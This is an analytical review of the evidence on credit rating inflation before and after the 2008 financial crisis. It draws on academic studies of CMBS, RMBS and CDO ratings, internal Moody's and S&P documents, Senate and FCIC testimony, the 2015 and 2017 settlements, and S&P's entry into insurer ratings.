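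The study by He and colleagues is evidence that rating agencies catered to large issuers. Competition could make this worse, because a large issuer has more power over an agency if it can take its business elsewhere. But the study did not compare markets with more and less competition. Its results would also be much the same if large issuers had sold worse loans and investors had noticed this while the agencies unintentionally missed it.

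### Commercial mortgages

Commercial mortgages are a cleaner test of whether standards loosened, because the loans changed much less. Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, tracked 582 American CMBS deals from 1995 to 2008. Subordination fell for every grade between 1996 and 2007, and by 2006 about 88 percent of new CMBS had a AAA rating. Yet the average loan stayed between 65 and 70 percent of the property's value throughout, and the average property's earnings rose from about 1.5 times its debt payments in 2000 to about 1.6 times in 2007.

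This doesn't establish why the agencies lowered their requirements. Commercial mortgage-backed securities were fairly new in the mid-1990s, and a common view before the crisis was that the agencies had started out too strict and relaxed as they saw how small the losses were.

Competition could affect ratings through the way issuers hired agencies. Chu's *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* describes how an issuer asked each agency how much subordination it would require for AAA, then chose which agencies to hire and built the deal to satisfy the strictest of those. Suppose an issuer needs two ratings, and the only two agencies would require 14 and 18 percent. The deal must have 18 percent. If a third agency would accept 15 percent, the issuer can drop the strictest one and sell the deal with 15 percent, even though no agency has changed its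 requirement. The agency that asked for 18 percent earns nothing from the deal and has a reason to ask for less next time. Cohen's *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (2011) likewise argues that shopping may weaken agencies' incentives to give accurate opinions.

Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, provide the most direct evidence on competition in mortgage securities. Using deals from 2002 to 2007, they measured Fitch's share of the CMBS market and estimated how likely each deal's issuer was to hire Fitch. After controlling for deal characteristics, they found that subordination was lower where either measure was higher.

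Fitch's share of the whole market varies only over time, so anything else that changed during the boom could explain that half of the result. The measure for individual deals is more convincing because it also varies among deals sold at the same time. But unlike the corporate bond data, it can't separate shopping from catering, since the example above would produce lower subordination either way.

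Stanton and Wallace favour another explanation, based on bank capital rules. Until 2002, an American bank that held $100 million of investment-grade CMBS needed $8 million of capital against them. From January 2002, it needed only $1.6 million if the securities were rated AAA or AA, while the requirement for ordinary commercial mortgages stayed at $8 million. This gave banks a strong reason to want high ratings on CMBS, whether or not they believed the ratings were accurate. As the models of capital rules predict, an agency can then sell a high rating without doing much research.

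As this explanation implies, yields on AAA and AA CMBS fell after the change relative to corporate bonds with the same grades, while yields on BBB CMBS did not. From 1998 to 2010, upgrades to AA or better made up 21 percent of rating changes for lower-rated CMBS and 12 percent for lower-rated RMBS, whose capital treatment had not changed. The difference was largest in 2001 and 2002.

But subordination had been falling for about five years before the rule took effect. Banks also held only 8.5 percent of CMBS in 2007. Insurers held half, and their capital charge for AAA bonds stayed at 0.3 percent after the rule. The rule is therefore a better explanation for the rise in the price of highly rated CMBS than for the agencies' loosening of standards since 1996. It also cannot easily account for the differences that Cohen and Manuszak found between deals, since it was in force for nearly all of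 their sample.

### How much the AAA bonds lost

The strongest evidence against the usual story comes from investors' actual losses. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, spent months assembling payment records for more than 140,000 mortgage securities without government backing. For those issued up to 2008, they added up the losses to the end of 2013:

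| Type of loan | Loss on AAA securities | Loss on other investment-grade securities | Loss on all securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime (mostly loans too large for government backing) | 1.3% | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| Alt-A | 6.5% | 57.3% | 10.9% |
| Subprime | 0.4% | 51.4% | 10.0% |

AAA securities as a whole lost 2.2 percent of their principal, or $95 billion out of $4.4 trillion. Those issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8 percent. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was "modest", and that their losses are a poor explanation for a worldwide financial crisis.

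These losses are much smaller than many people remember, but large for AAA securities. Moody's published table allows a AAA security an expected loss of 0.0055 percent over ten years, and 2.2 percent is 400 times that. But an expected loss is an average over everything that might have happened, including futures in which house prices didn't crash, so this comparison is too harsh. If AAA securities would have lost nothing in those futures, the ratings were right as long as the chance of such a crash was no more than 1 in 400. The limit is 1 in 76 for subprime AAA securities alone, and below 1 in 1,000 for Alt-A. By this test, someone who put the chance at 1 in 50 would have thought subprime AAA ratings slightly too high and Alt-A ratings far too high.

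Counting downgrades exaggerates how much money investors lost. Moody's downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities from 2006 that it had rated AAA, but a AAA grade leaves so little room for losses that a security expected to lose 3 percent belongs near the bottom of investment grade.

Ospina and Uhlig cautiously agree that the agencies had become more generous. They found that later securities did worse even after accounting for the rise and fall of house prices in the states where the homes were. But they challenge the claim that looser standards caused the losses.

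Subordination explains much of the difference in AAA losses between loan types. Subprime pools lost about 10 percent, well within their average subordination of 17.6 percent, so most AAA holders were safe even under the looser standard. Alt-A pools lost 10.9 percent but had only 6.9 percent subordination. In an average Alt-A deal, the remaining 4 points of loss would have fallen on AAA holders, costing them 4.3 percent of their money. Three more points of subordination, about what the loosening had removed, would have cut that to 1.1 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from two studies and losses varied widely between deals. It suggests that looser standards cost AAA investors a lot in Alt-A and little in subprime, where the standard had loosened most.

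Stanton and Wallace found that if commercial mortgage deals from 2005 had used the subordination levels of 2000, the senior bonds in most of them would have lost nothing. In an earlier version, *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009*, they also found that defaults on commercial mortgages were in line with those of the 1970s and 1980s. The agencies could therefore have protected senior investors by requiring enough subordination to withstand a downturn like earlier ones.

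### The bonds below AAA

Subprime losses fell mainly on the tranches below AAA, many of which went into CDOs. In *Lemons and CDOs*, Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) examined which ones did. They matched a list of the contents of 528 CDOs, which the hedge fund Pershing Square had put online in January 2008, to a database of about 86,000 mortgage and other asset-backed securities.

Between July 2007 and July 2009, S&P downgraded securities outside collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) by an average of 3 notches. Securities inside CDOs fell at least 3 notches further than those outside with the same initial rating. Even after Faltin-Traeger and Mayer controlled for initial yield, type of loan, date and other visible features, downgrades were 50 to 100 percent more severe inside CDOs.

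The agencies' methods encouraged CDO builders to pick bad bonds. A CDO's rating relied on the existing ratings of its bonds, so a AA bond that cost $95 because traders thought it riskier counted the same as one that cost $100, and the builder could save money by buying the cheaper one. A small error in rating the original bonds could become a large one in rating the CDO, because builders sought out the most overrated bonds.

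More ratings did not prevent this. The worst group of bonds averaged 2.5 ratings each, compared with 2.1 for bonds outside CDOs. These bonds appeared both in ordinary CDOs and in synthetic ones, which bet on bonds without having to own them. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer did not test whether competition had made the original ratings too generous, but their results suggest that requiring an extra rating would not have been enough to protect investors.

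Ospina and Uhlig left CDOs out of their calculations, so their low figure for AAA losses excludes the AAA securities that did worst. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite an estimate by Larry Cordell and colleagues that $641 billion of CDOs would eventually lose $420 billion. The mortgage securities that Ospina and Uhlig studied lost less than $350 billion in total. The CDO figure can be larger because investors in several synthetic CDOs could bet on the same bond, although those who took the other side of the bets gained what these investors lost.

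Subordination determines who bears the losses on a pool of mortgages, but does not change how many homeowners default. Ratings could have increased defaults only by helping lenders make loans they would otherwise have refused. Ashcraft and colleagues think this is likely for low-documentation loans, since good ratings made those loans cheaper to fund, but they did not estimate how many depended on the ratings.

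## Internal documents, testimony and legal settlements

Researchers can tell from data on ratings and losses that an agency loosened its standards, but they have to infer why. Investigators who could demand documents were also able to read the emails that managers and analysts wrote while setting those standards.

Three American inquiries drew on this material. SEC staff examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch for nearly a year and reported in July 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed former rating agency employees and took their testimony in 2010. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in April 2011.

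According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008), SEC staff were concerned that market share could influence ratings and criteria, and that people who worked on ratings could also take part in fee discussions. The SEC said all three agencies had agreed to reforms. Its staff quoted emails without naming the agency. In one, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies*, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Senate exhibits later showed that the analyst worked at S&P.

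### Lost deals and S&P's criteria

In May 2004 S&P lost a large mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's. An S&P employee, Yu-Tsung Chang, told senior colleagues that S&P had asked for at least 10 percent more credit support (protection against losses, mainly subordination) than Moody's had. Chang thought it was too late to win back the deal, but said S&P had to "address this now" for the sake of future deals.

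In August 2004, an S&P manager wrote that colleagues would meet that week to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of "the ongoing threat of losing deals". The email is among the most quoted in the record, but it describes only a plan to discuss a change, which S&P might have decided against.

The evidence about S&P's main CDO model is stronger because S&P agreed to the facts. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, part of a 2015 settlement, describes S&P's work on a new version of CDO Evaluator, the program that simulated defaults in a CDO's pool. In 2004 the head of S&P's global CDO group set two goals for the new version. It should do little harm to S&P's business in CDOs of speculative-grade assets, and it should improve results for investment-grade deals by two or three notches so that S&P would gain market share in synthetic CDOs. When a senior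 analyst proposed changes that would have lost S&P business, the group head objected. In May he told colleagues to try out a table of default rates on customers, and he later said that business considerations were part of the reason.

S&P never adopted that table. The goals still matter because the group head chose the size of the improvement, two notches, for its effect on market share and before the analysis was finished. Two notches might have been right if the old model had been too harsh.

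S&P planned to release the new version of its CDO model soon after July 11, 2005, and sent details to several investment banks. One replied that S&P's old model had given the best results of the three agencies for CDOs of lower-rated assets. The bank said the new version would give up that advantage, while Moody's and Fitch would still be more generous on high-quality pools. The manager who ran the group said S&P then "toned down and slowed down" the launch. Wachovia's analysts had suspected that year that a generous model helped explain S&P's large market share, and this client made much the same point in its reply.

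In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote that the firm could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if it had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". In June he warned colleagues that bending criteria to win a deal put the whole S&P franchise at risk. The agencies made the same argument about reputation in public, and Parisi was using it to try to stop his own firm from bending its criteria.

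Rating agencies didn't always give in to threats of lost business. In May 2006 a UBS banker told S&P that its new mortgage criteria could leave its ratings five notches below Moody's, and that UBS might have to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs. Thomas Warrack, a senior manager at S&P, told a colleague that the new model was more conservative and would require more credit support. He added that S&P had not meant to lose many deals over it.

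### Kolchinsky's two refusals

Eric Kolchinsky ran the Moody's group that rated CDOs of subprime bonds for most of 2007. In *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky* (2010), he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about two deals he had turned down. The first was in 2000, when he had just joined Moody's and decided that it could not rate a deal backed only by loans to telecommunications companies. His managers praised his work even though Moody's lost a lucrative fee. Many telecom loans defaulted soon afterwards.

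Eric Kolchinsky, who headed the subprime CDO group at Moody's, testified that he managed to refuse only one deal. The banker hired another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. When a deal needs two ratings and three agencies offer them, no single agency can stop it. An agency that refuses loses its fee without making investors safer, so even an analyst who cared about investors could easily conclude that refusing was pointless.

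Kolchinsky said that nobody at Moody's explicitly ordered lower standards. Managers circulated market share figures and expected their staff to justify every deal that Moody's had missed. In October 2007, for instance, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, the heads of the CDO group were asked by email whether they should worry that Moody's share of deals had dropped from over 98 percent to 94 percent. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president, described similar unspoken pressure, testifying that managers did not object to an accurate answer as long as it did not threaten market share and revenue (Froeba 2010).

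Many CDOs had begun to include bets on the ABX, an index of 20 subprime deals, so the same few deals could damage all of them at once. Kolchinsky also said that Moody's had a method for limiting this exposure ready to publish in October 2006 but held it back because of market share.

In September 2007 a colleague told Kolchinsky that Moody's was about to downgrade subprime bonds issued in 2006 broadly and severely. The ratings of new CDOs relied on those bonds' existing ratings, so Kolchinsky argued that continuing to use ratings he knew were wrong would be securities fraud. His manager declined to act. Kolchinsky then went to the head of credit policy, and on September 21 Moody's announced a procedure for marking the bonds down when it rated CDOs. About six weeks later Moody's asked him to leave the group and offered him a lower position.

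A manager whom Moody's had demoted testified that the firm took analysts off deals when bankers asked. His demotion gave him reason to think badly of Moody's, and he didn't name the deal he refused, so nobody can check how it turned out. But other testimony supports his claim about the removal of analysts. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, told the Senate subcommittee that this had happened to him at the request of several banks, and his former superior confirmed it. Yuri Yoshizawa, who headed the derivatives group, agreed that she had moved analysts but said she did it to protect them from abusive bankers. She could not remember ever banning a banker instead.

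### The warning to Moody's directors

On October 21, 2007, Raymond McDaniel, Moody's chief executive, sent a confidential memorandum to accompany papers for the company's directors. *Credit Policy issues at Moody's suggested by the subprime/liquidity crisis* (McDaniel, 2007) is usually attributed to McDaniel, but Andy Kimball, the chief credit officer, told Senate staff that he had written it himself.

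Kimball began the memorandum with Fitch, which issuers in a growing number of markets could use in place of either Moody's or S&P. In some markets, a rating from any one of the three was enough. Ideally, he wrote, agencies would compete mainly on the quality of their ratings, but quality takes years to measure. If that were the only problem, agencies would compete on price and service and make smaller profits, as many other businesses do. He thought the real problem was that some markets penalised quality, because issuers hired whichever agency required the least protection for the highest rating. He wrote that this kind of competition, if unchecked, could endanger the whole financial system.

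This is close to what the theorists describe. It also suggests how Fitch might have put pressure on the older agencies, which researchers studying corporate bonds could not observe. Kimball recalled that, as head of corporate ratings, he had given his managers targets for both market share and quality, but hardly any advice on how to reconcile them. Moody's evidently faced some of the same pressure in corporate bonds, though his admission doesn't show whether any rating changed.

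He then reviewed the safeguards and found each one weak. Committees, not individuals, decide ratings, but a committee can also have market share in mind. Published criteria limit a committee's discretion, but usually leave plenty of room for the market to influence it. Moody's was about to bar anyone with a market share target from chairing a rating committee and to weaken the link between a unit's revenue and its managers' pay. Even so, he wrote, "This does NOT solve the problem".

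In the memorandum, Kimball also attributed the failure to complacency, an explanation that people who quote it usually leave out. Kimball called the mortgage teams conscientious, bright people who badly wanted to get ratings right. But they had rated mortgage securities successfully for 24 years, with house prices rising and upgrades far outnumbering downgrades. They fine-tuned a system that worked and didn't ask whether they had merely been lucky, a mistake that an agency with no competitors could also have made.

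Kimball wrote three months after the mass downgrades, when blaming the market was convenient. But he also blamed Moody's for underfunding its models, and he was writing for directors, not the public.

People at each agency tended to think that its rivals were more lenient. McDaniel said that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and made everything investment grade. In December 2003 Brian Clarkson, who later became Moody's president, attributed a fall in Moody's share of CMBS ratings from 84 to 75 percent mainly to competitors easing their standards. Chang, at S&P, thought Moody's was the lenient one. These complaints are weaker evidence of lax standards than they seem. If two agencies are equally strict on average but differ at random from deal to deal, each will lose the deals on which it happens to ask for more protection. Managers at each agency investigate the deals they lost, so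 both will conclude that the other is undercutting them.

### The settlements of 2015 and 2017

The US government sued S&P in 2013 for misrepresenting the risk of mortgage securities and CDOs, as did 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P settled in 2015, and Moody's reached its own settlement in 2017.

| | S&P, February 2015 | Moody's, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $1.375 billion | $864 million |
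| To the Department of Justice | $687.5 million | $437.5 million |
| To the states | $687.5 million, shared by 19 states and the District of Columbia | $426.3 million, shared by 21 states and the District of Columbia |

S&P neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as the law firm Orrick noted in *DOJ and State AGs Announce Settlement with Credit Rating Agency* (2015), but S&P did agree to the statement of facts. Attorney General Eric Holder said that S&P had thereby acknowledged "improper conduct", but the statement only lists events and contains no judgment of them. S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for S&P's 2011 downgrade of the United States, and acknowledged that the evidence did not support it.

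Besides CDO Evaluator, the statement covers S&P's slowness to downgrade subprime securities. As with CDOs, a separate team at S&P monitored the ratings of mortgage securities after they were first sold. In November 2006 the team's head, Ernestine Warner, sent executives a spreadsheet titled "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals that S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the protection for the lowest-rated tranche.

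On February 7, 2007, the monitoring team recommended a public warning on the lower tranches of about 30 deals and a confidential watch on about 20 more. According to the meeting's agenda, S&P would take further action once staff had discussed and understood how that action would affect the structured finance business. Five days later, a committee that included people from the team rating new deals decided to issue warnings on 18 tranches from just 11 deals. Warner wrote that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives would not let her downgrade as she wanted because they feared hurting the business.

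From February until July 10, when it put 612 subprime securities under review, S&P kept rating CDOs full of subprime bonds without allowing for the downgrades its own analysts expected. Of the conduct S&P acknowledged, this is the hardest to explain as an honest mistake about house prices, because the analysts had already noticed the problem. It has less to do with competition between agencies, though, because an agency with no rivals would also lose fees if its downgrades shut down the market for new deals.

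According to the Department of Justice, Moody's acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard than the one it published. Griffin and Tang had found that S&P also applied a more lenient standard than its published one. Orrick reported that the statement of facts in the Moody's settlement described potential conflicts of interest in charging issuers. Moody's (2017) emphasised that the settlement contained no finding that it had violated any law.

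The $864 million was more than a third of Moody's total revenue in 2007, but Moody's paid it nearly ten years after the downgrades and nine years after Clarkson had left. A manager trying to meet a market share target in 2006 would therefore have had little reason to fear such a penalty.

### How the agencies answered

Moody's replied that it had foreseen trouble and acted on it. *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* lists public warnings about the mortgage market and cites the extra protection Moody's had required on subprime deals. However, Ashcraft and colleagues found that from 2005 protection had not kept pace with the riskier loans. When Senator Carl Levin asked McDaniel whether Moody's strongly emphasized market share, he said the emphasis was on "market coverage", Courthouse News reported. Kolchinsky saw no real difference between market share and market coverage.

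The agencies could also argue that they changed criteria for analytical reasons and that talking to clients was part of doing it well. A bank that arranges CDOs may know more about them than the agency does. Kimball wrote that bankers' arguments sometimes improved the agency's judgement and sometimes made it worse. This defence is a fair reply to the many emails in which an analyst gives way on a technical point, but it doesn't excuse the goals for CDO Evaluator, which mentioned market share.

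The other main defence is that few people foresaw the housing collapse. The Senate report disputes this by citing 2006 emails in which S&P employees called the mortgage market frightening and predicted an ugly year. Several of these employees worked in the group that evaluated loan servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, and were sharing newspaper articles. People who expected more defaults also did not necessarily expect AAA bonds to fail. In September 2005 S&P published a study of a simulated housing decline in which, according to its title, only the lowest-rated deals defaulted. Even the bank regulator whose 2004 warning the Senate report quotes thought a nationwide plunge in house prices was unlikely.

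Richard Gugliada, a former head of S&P's CDO group, told Senate staff that S&P had set the correlation between mortgage securities at 40 out of 100 when it should have been 80 or 90. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's manager, accepted that mortgage ratings had involved some modelling error but thought the main cause was a focus on business and market share, according to notes of his interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). Gary Witt (2010), who had managed Moody's CDO analysts, agreed that management focused on market share and profit margins. He also thought the agencies were too convenient a scapegoat, since investors should never have relied on ratings alone.

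The models were poor partly because the agencies spent so little on them, and some evidence suggests that competition was a reason to spend more. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model from 2002 to 2006. In an earlier exchange about whether to buy data, one of its managers wrote that the best argument for doing so was marketing, because S&P boasted about the size of its database. Frank Raiter, who ran mortgage ratings at S&P until 2005, said that management refused to pay for a better model because S&P already rated 92 percent or more of the market and had nothing to gain.

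### What the emails leave out

The Senate subcommittee published very little of the material its staff gathered. In *Investigating the Financial Crisis*, staff director Elise Bean (2016) recalled that the inquiry gathered over 50 million pages, though these covered banks and regulators as well as rating agencies. The subcommittee released 100 exhibits for its hearing on the agencies. Even if these averaged ten pages each, they would be only one page in 50,000. Of the rating agencies, the subcommittee studied only Moody's and S&P, Insurance Journal reported, so the public knows much less about what Fitch's managers were writing while they took business from the other two.

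The investigators wanted to explain a disaster, so they chose striking emails. Any firm with sales targets will produce messages about lost customers, even if its analysts ignore them. The investigators also released some emails favourable to the agencies. In July 2007 an S&P employee wrote that if the company got into serious trouble, the cause would be arrogance, because the employee had never seen a more ethical organisation.

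Internal emails can be ambiguous even when the full sequence of events is known, as with S&P's rating of Vertical, a CDO that UBS was in a hurry to sell in April 2007. The tranche intended to be rated BBB failed S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point. After another day's work, an analyst found a mistake that had made the model too strict, and the deal passed. S&P gave investment-grade ratings to eight of the nine tranches, and by the end of October Moody's had downgraded all but one of the deal's securities to junk. The mistake may well have been real, and if so the analyst was right to correct it. But analysts who look for mistakes only when a deal fails will find those that make the model too strict and miss those that make it too lenient. Over hundreds of deals, this would inflate ratings even if every correction were justified.

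The documents are most useful for showing that senior managers weighed market share when they set rating criteria, and that some did so on purpose. They can't show how many ratings would have been different if managers had ignored market share. Nobody has linked the emails to a full list of deals, and the most damaging exchange about CDO Evaluator concerns a table that S&P never used.

Froeba said that Moody's ratings stayed accurate for securities on which it faced no competition, but became indistinguishable from its rivals' ratings where it did compete. Researchers could check this claim, but matching ratings could also come from a shared mistake. A fair test therefore has to measure competition separately from accuracy and see whether the two change together when a new agency enters the market.

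## Other markets where a new agency entered

Raymond McDaniel of Moody's told the SEC in 2002, in testimony that Doherty and colleagues quote, that new rating agencies had usually tried to win business by offering higher ratings than the established agencies did. Fitch gave the most generous corporate bond ratings of the three big agencies, and the agencies that began rating structured securities after the crisis were more generous than the established ones. But when S&P started rating insurance companies in the late 1980s, it demanded more of an insurer than the existing agency did for a similar rating.

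### Why insurers paid a stricter agency

An insurer's financial strength rating grades its ability to pay claims. For most of the twentieth century, only A.M. Best published these ratings for American insurers. Its monopoly began to weaken after a liability insurance crisis in the mid-1980s and several natural disasters in the early 1990s bankrupted many insurers and led to criticism of A.M. Best.

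S&P entered the market for insurer ratings gradually. In 1991 it added ratings that insurers had not asked for, based on public data and capped at BBB until late 1994. It had full ratings on 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and on more than 250 by the end of the decade.

Nearly all of these insurers already had a rating from A.M. Best, and no regulation required them to have even one. Doherty and colleagues explain why some of them still paid for a second. In their model, an insurer's quality lies between 0 and 1, and customers will pay

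average quality − *a* × variance,

where the average and variance are those of all the insurers that a customer can't tell apart, and *a* measures how much customers dislike uncertainty. If quality is spread evenly over a range of width *w*, its variance is *w*²/12.

Suppose A.M. Best gives the same grade to every insurer between 0.6 and 0.8, and *a* is 6. The average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.0033, so customers pay 0.68. S&P then offers a grade that requires at least 0.7, and every insurer that qualifies buys it. Customers pay these insurers 0.745. They infer that insurers without the S&P grade are below 0.7 and pay those insurers only 0.645. The second rating is worth 0.1 to a strong insurer, so S&P can charge up to that amount. If S&P had instead accepted everyone above 0.6, customers would have learned nothing new from its grade, and no insurer would have paid for it.

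The model also predicts that insurers are most likely to buy a second rating when their customers care most about precision. Households have little reason to study an insurer's finances, because state guarantee funds protect their car and home policies. Businesses have more at stake, and their brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A-. Insurers that sold mostly to businesses were indeed more likely to buy a rating from S&P.

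### Measuring how strict S&P was

To compare the two agencies, Doherty and colleagues needed an independent measure of insurers' health. They estimated each insurer's chance of failing within a year from 19 financial ratios, its size, and its form of ownership. The estimates correctly classified 82 percent of the insurers that were about to fail and 83 percent of the others.

From 1989 through 1998, the average insurer rated by S&P had an estimated chance of failure 56 percent lower than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best, yet the two agencies' average grades were about the same. When both agencies rated an insurer, they agreed 58 percent of the time. S&P gave the lower grade 38 percent of the time and the higher grade 4 percent of the time.

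On a scale of four broad grades, S&P's ratings were 0.35 of a grade lower on average. This simple comparison understates the difference, because insurers were more likely to approach S&P if they expected to do well. A statistical correction for that choice raises the difference to 0.43 of a grade.

A.M. Best seems to have responded to S&P by giving customers more information. In 1992 it split its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+, and split B+ similarly. The split at the top was informative, since A++ insurers had an average estimated failure rate of 0.18 percent a year, compared with 0.27 percent for A+ insurers. The rate for S&P's AAA insurers was 0.16 percent. Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove A.M. Best was responding to S&P.

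This is good evidence that a new agency can be stricter than the existing one, though the two agencies used different scales, which Doherty and colleagues matched by comparing the verbal descriptions of each grade. Their tests also measure strictness, and stricter grades don't necessarily predict failures better. The difference in quality between the two agencies' customers generally narrowed as S&P grew and was no longer significant in 2000, so S&P may have been strictest while it was establishing itself.

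Strict ratings in this market did not depend entirely on a new rival. Basten and Kartasheva (2025) report in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions* that A.M. Best, the former monopolist, now assesses insurers' exposure to natural disasters more strictly than American regulators do in their capital standards.

### New agencies in structured finance

Flynn and Ghent (2016), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that new agencies in structured finance gave higher ratings than the established ones after 2008. The newcomers did so even though the three big agencies' bad reputation in that market might have given a strict one an opening like the one S&P had found in insurance. The difference in ratings was largest for interest-only tranches, whose holders receive some of the pool's interest but none of its principal.

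The established agencies' ratings also became more generous in products where the new agencies had a larger share. Flynn and Ghent call this evidence suggestive, although they used measures of market share that the established agencies' ratings should not have influenced. They note that inflating ratings brought in little extra fee income in these years. An agency whose reputation was already ruined also had less to lose, so the period doesn't give a simple test of whether concern for reputation restrains rating inflation.

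In commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), issuers' hiring practices favored lenient agencies. An SEC judge described them in *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017), a case against the former head of S&P's CMBS group. Issuers typically wanted two ratings, including one from Moody's, S&P or Fitch. According to some of the evidence, they didn't care which agency supplied the other. A new agency could therefore sell the second rating without much of a reputation, because investors relied on the first.

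As before the crisis, issuers chose rating agencies after hearing how much subordination each would require. The agencies estimated this in about two weeks from a sample of the loans.

ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reported that DBRS and Kroll, two smaller agencies, took CMBS business from the big three around 2013 and 2014, and that some investors warned their ratings were too generous. Banks avoided Moody's after it asked for more protection on the riskiest CMBS. A large agency could also be the lenient one. S&P rated 75 percent of the deals backed by a single borrower's loans in 2014, according to FA Magazine's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P* (2014). Analysts at Nomura thought fewer of these deals might be sold if S&P did not rate them, because Moody's and Fitch required more subordination.

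### S&P loses its customers

S&P dominated single-borrower deals even though issuers had recently stopped hiring it for conduit/fusion deals, another kind of CMBS. Conduit/fusion deals combine many smaller commercial mortgages with a few large ones.

The trouble began when S&P changed how it tested whether a property earned enough to cover its loan payments. S&P divided the property's yearly cash flow by the yearly payment, and a result below 1 meant the property could not cover its debt. To be cautious, S&P had used the higher of the actual payment and a standard one from its published criteria. In December 2010 it began using the average of that higher figure and the actual payment.

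Suppose a property earns $750,000 a year, its actual loan payment is $600,000 and the standard payment is $800,000. The old method gives 750 ÷ 800, or 0.94, so the property fails. The new method uses a payment of $700,000 and gives 1.07, so it passes. With fewer predicted defaults, S&P could approve a larger AAA tranche.

S&P used the new method for several deals, but its reports to investors still showed results from the old one. In July 2011 investors questioned a deal in which S&P had given a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with only 14.5 percent subordination, although its criteria set 19 percent for a typical pool. S&P then withdrew its preliminary ratings from two deals, including a $1.5 billion deal from Goldman Sachs that was almost complete. Issuers and investors were furious, and S&P got no conduit/fusion business for over a year.

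S&P published new criteria in September 2012 and began winning deals again within weeks. JP Morgan hired S&P and three other agencies that October, and some investors thought the bank had included the others to calm worries about S&P.

### Was S&P more lenient when it returned?

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches. Their sample was 153 fusion deals sold from 2008 to 2014, of which S&P had rated 32. Comparing ratings of the same tranche removes the effect of differences in loan quality, which had complicated the research on Fitch and corporate bonds. Baghai and Becker then measured how much S&P's position relative to the other two agencies changed after July 2011.

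Before that date, S&P had not disagreed with Moody's or Fitch about a single tranche in these deals. Afterwards its ratings were higher by about a tenth of a notch on average:

| Sample | How much more generous S&P became, in notches |
|---|---|
| All tranches | 0.09 |
| Leaving out tranches that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 |
| Issuers with an above-median share of the market | 0.14 |
| Issuers with a below-median share | 0.03 (not significant) |
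| Deals of above-median size | 0.11 |
| Deals of below-median size | 0.04 (not significant) |

S&P's ratings of other kinds of CMBS, where it had kept its business, did not change significantly compared with Moody's and Fitch's, so a general change at S&P or its rivals is an unlikely explanation. The results for large issuers and large deals also suggest that S&P was catering to its most valuable customers. By one estimate, S&P's share of fusion deals fell by 70 percentage points relative to its rivals' while issuers were avoiding it, and later recovered about 28 of those points. Baghai and Becker caution that lower fees or other changes could have contributed to the recovery.

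The figure of a tenth of a notch is a poor measure of how far S&P's standards had loosened. As with CDOs, an issuer could size a tranche to satisfy the stricter agency, so ratings could match even when standards differed. For the same reason, the perfect agreement before July 2011 doesn't prove that the agencies had been equally strict.

Ratings shopping could also explain some of the change. Issuers had good reason to avoid S&P after 2011, so they might have hired it only for deals where it happened to be unusually lenient.

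Baghai and Becker's view that the July 2011 episode was a procedural mistake, with little connection to the level of S&P's ratings, is doubtful. According to the legal blog SEC Actions, S&P changed its calculation after its business in these deals had declined, and the change generally made deals look better. If S&P was already loosening its standards to win customers, it may have loosened them further after losing all of those customers in 2011.

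The motive for the earlier change is still in dispute. In 2017 the judge in the case against Barbara Duka, who had led S&P's CMBS group, found no evidence that she had made the change for commercial reasons. He held only that she had negligently failed to ensure that investors knew about it, and fined her $7,500. His decision was not final, and the SEC sent the case to a new judge because of a 2018 Supreme Court ruling. The SEC later made its own findings and imposed sanctions and a cease-and-desist order on Duka.

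### The Great Depression study

The evidence about S&P's 2012 criteria is stronger, because an S&P employee took notes on the analysis as it changed. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) describes how S&P justified a target of about 20 percent subordination for AAA bonds. S&P often used the Great Depression as its benchmark for AAA, so it asked a senior employee to estimate how much commercial mortgages would lose in similar conditions.

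His early subordination estimates went above 50 percent. In April 2012 he noted that a committee had considered 20 percent and added, "not sure of justification". When he finished his independent analysis, his estimate was 29.5 percent. On a $1 billion pool, that would allow $705 million of AAA bonds, compared with $800 million at 20 percent.

After discussions with the group that rated new deals, he left out defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve, which included many of those with the worst losses. The results now supported 20 percent. The study also included loans made as early as 1900, many of which the Depression never affected, and it discounted the losses, contrary to industry practice. S&P published it in June 2012 without adequately explaining these choices.

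The employee complained privately that the article had become a "sales pitch" for the criteria, but in a later self-evaluation he praised his own part in it and wrote of balancing "the best theoretical solution and the best business solution".

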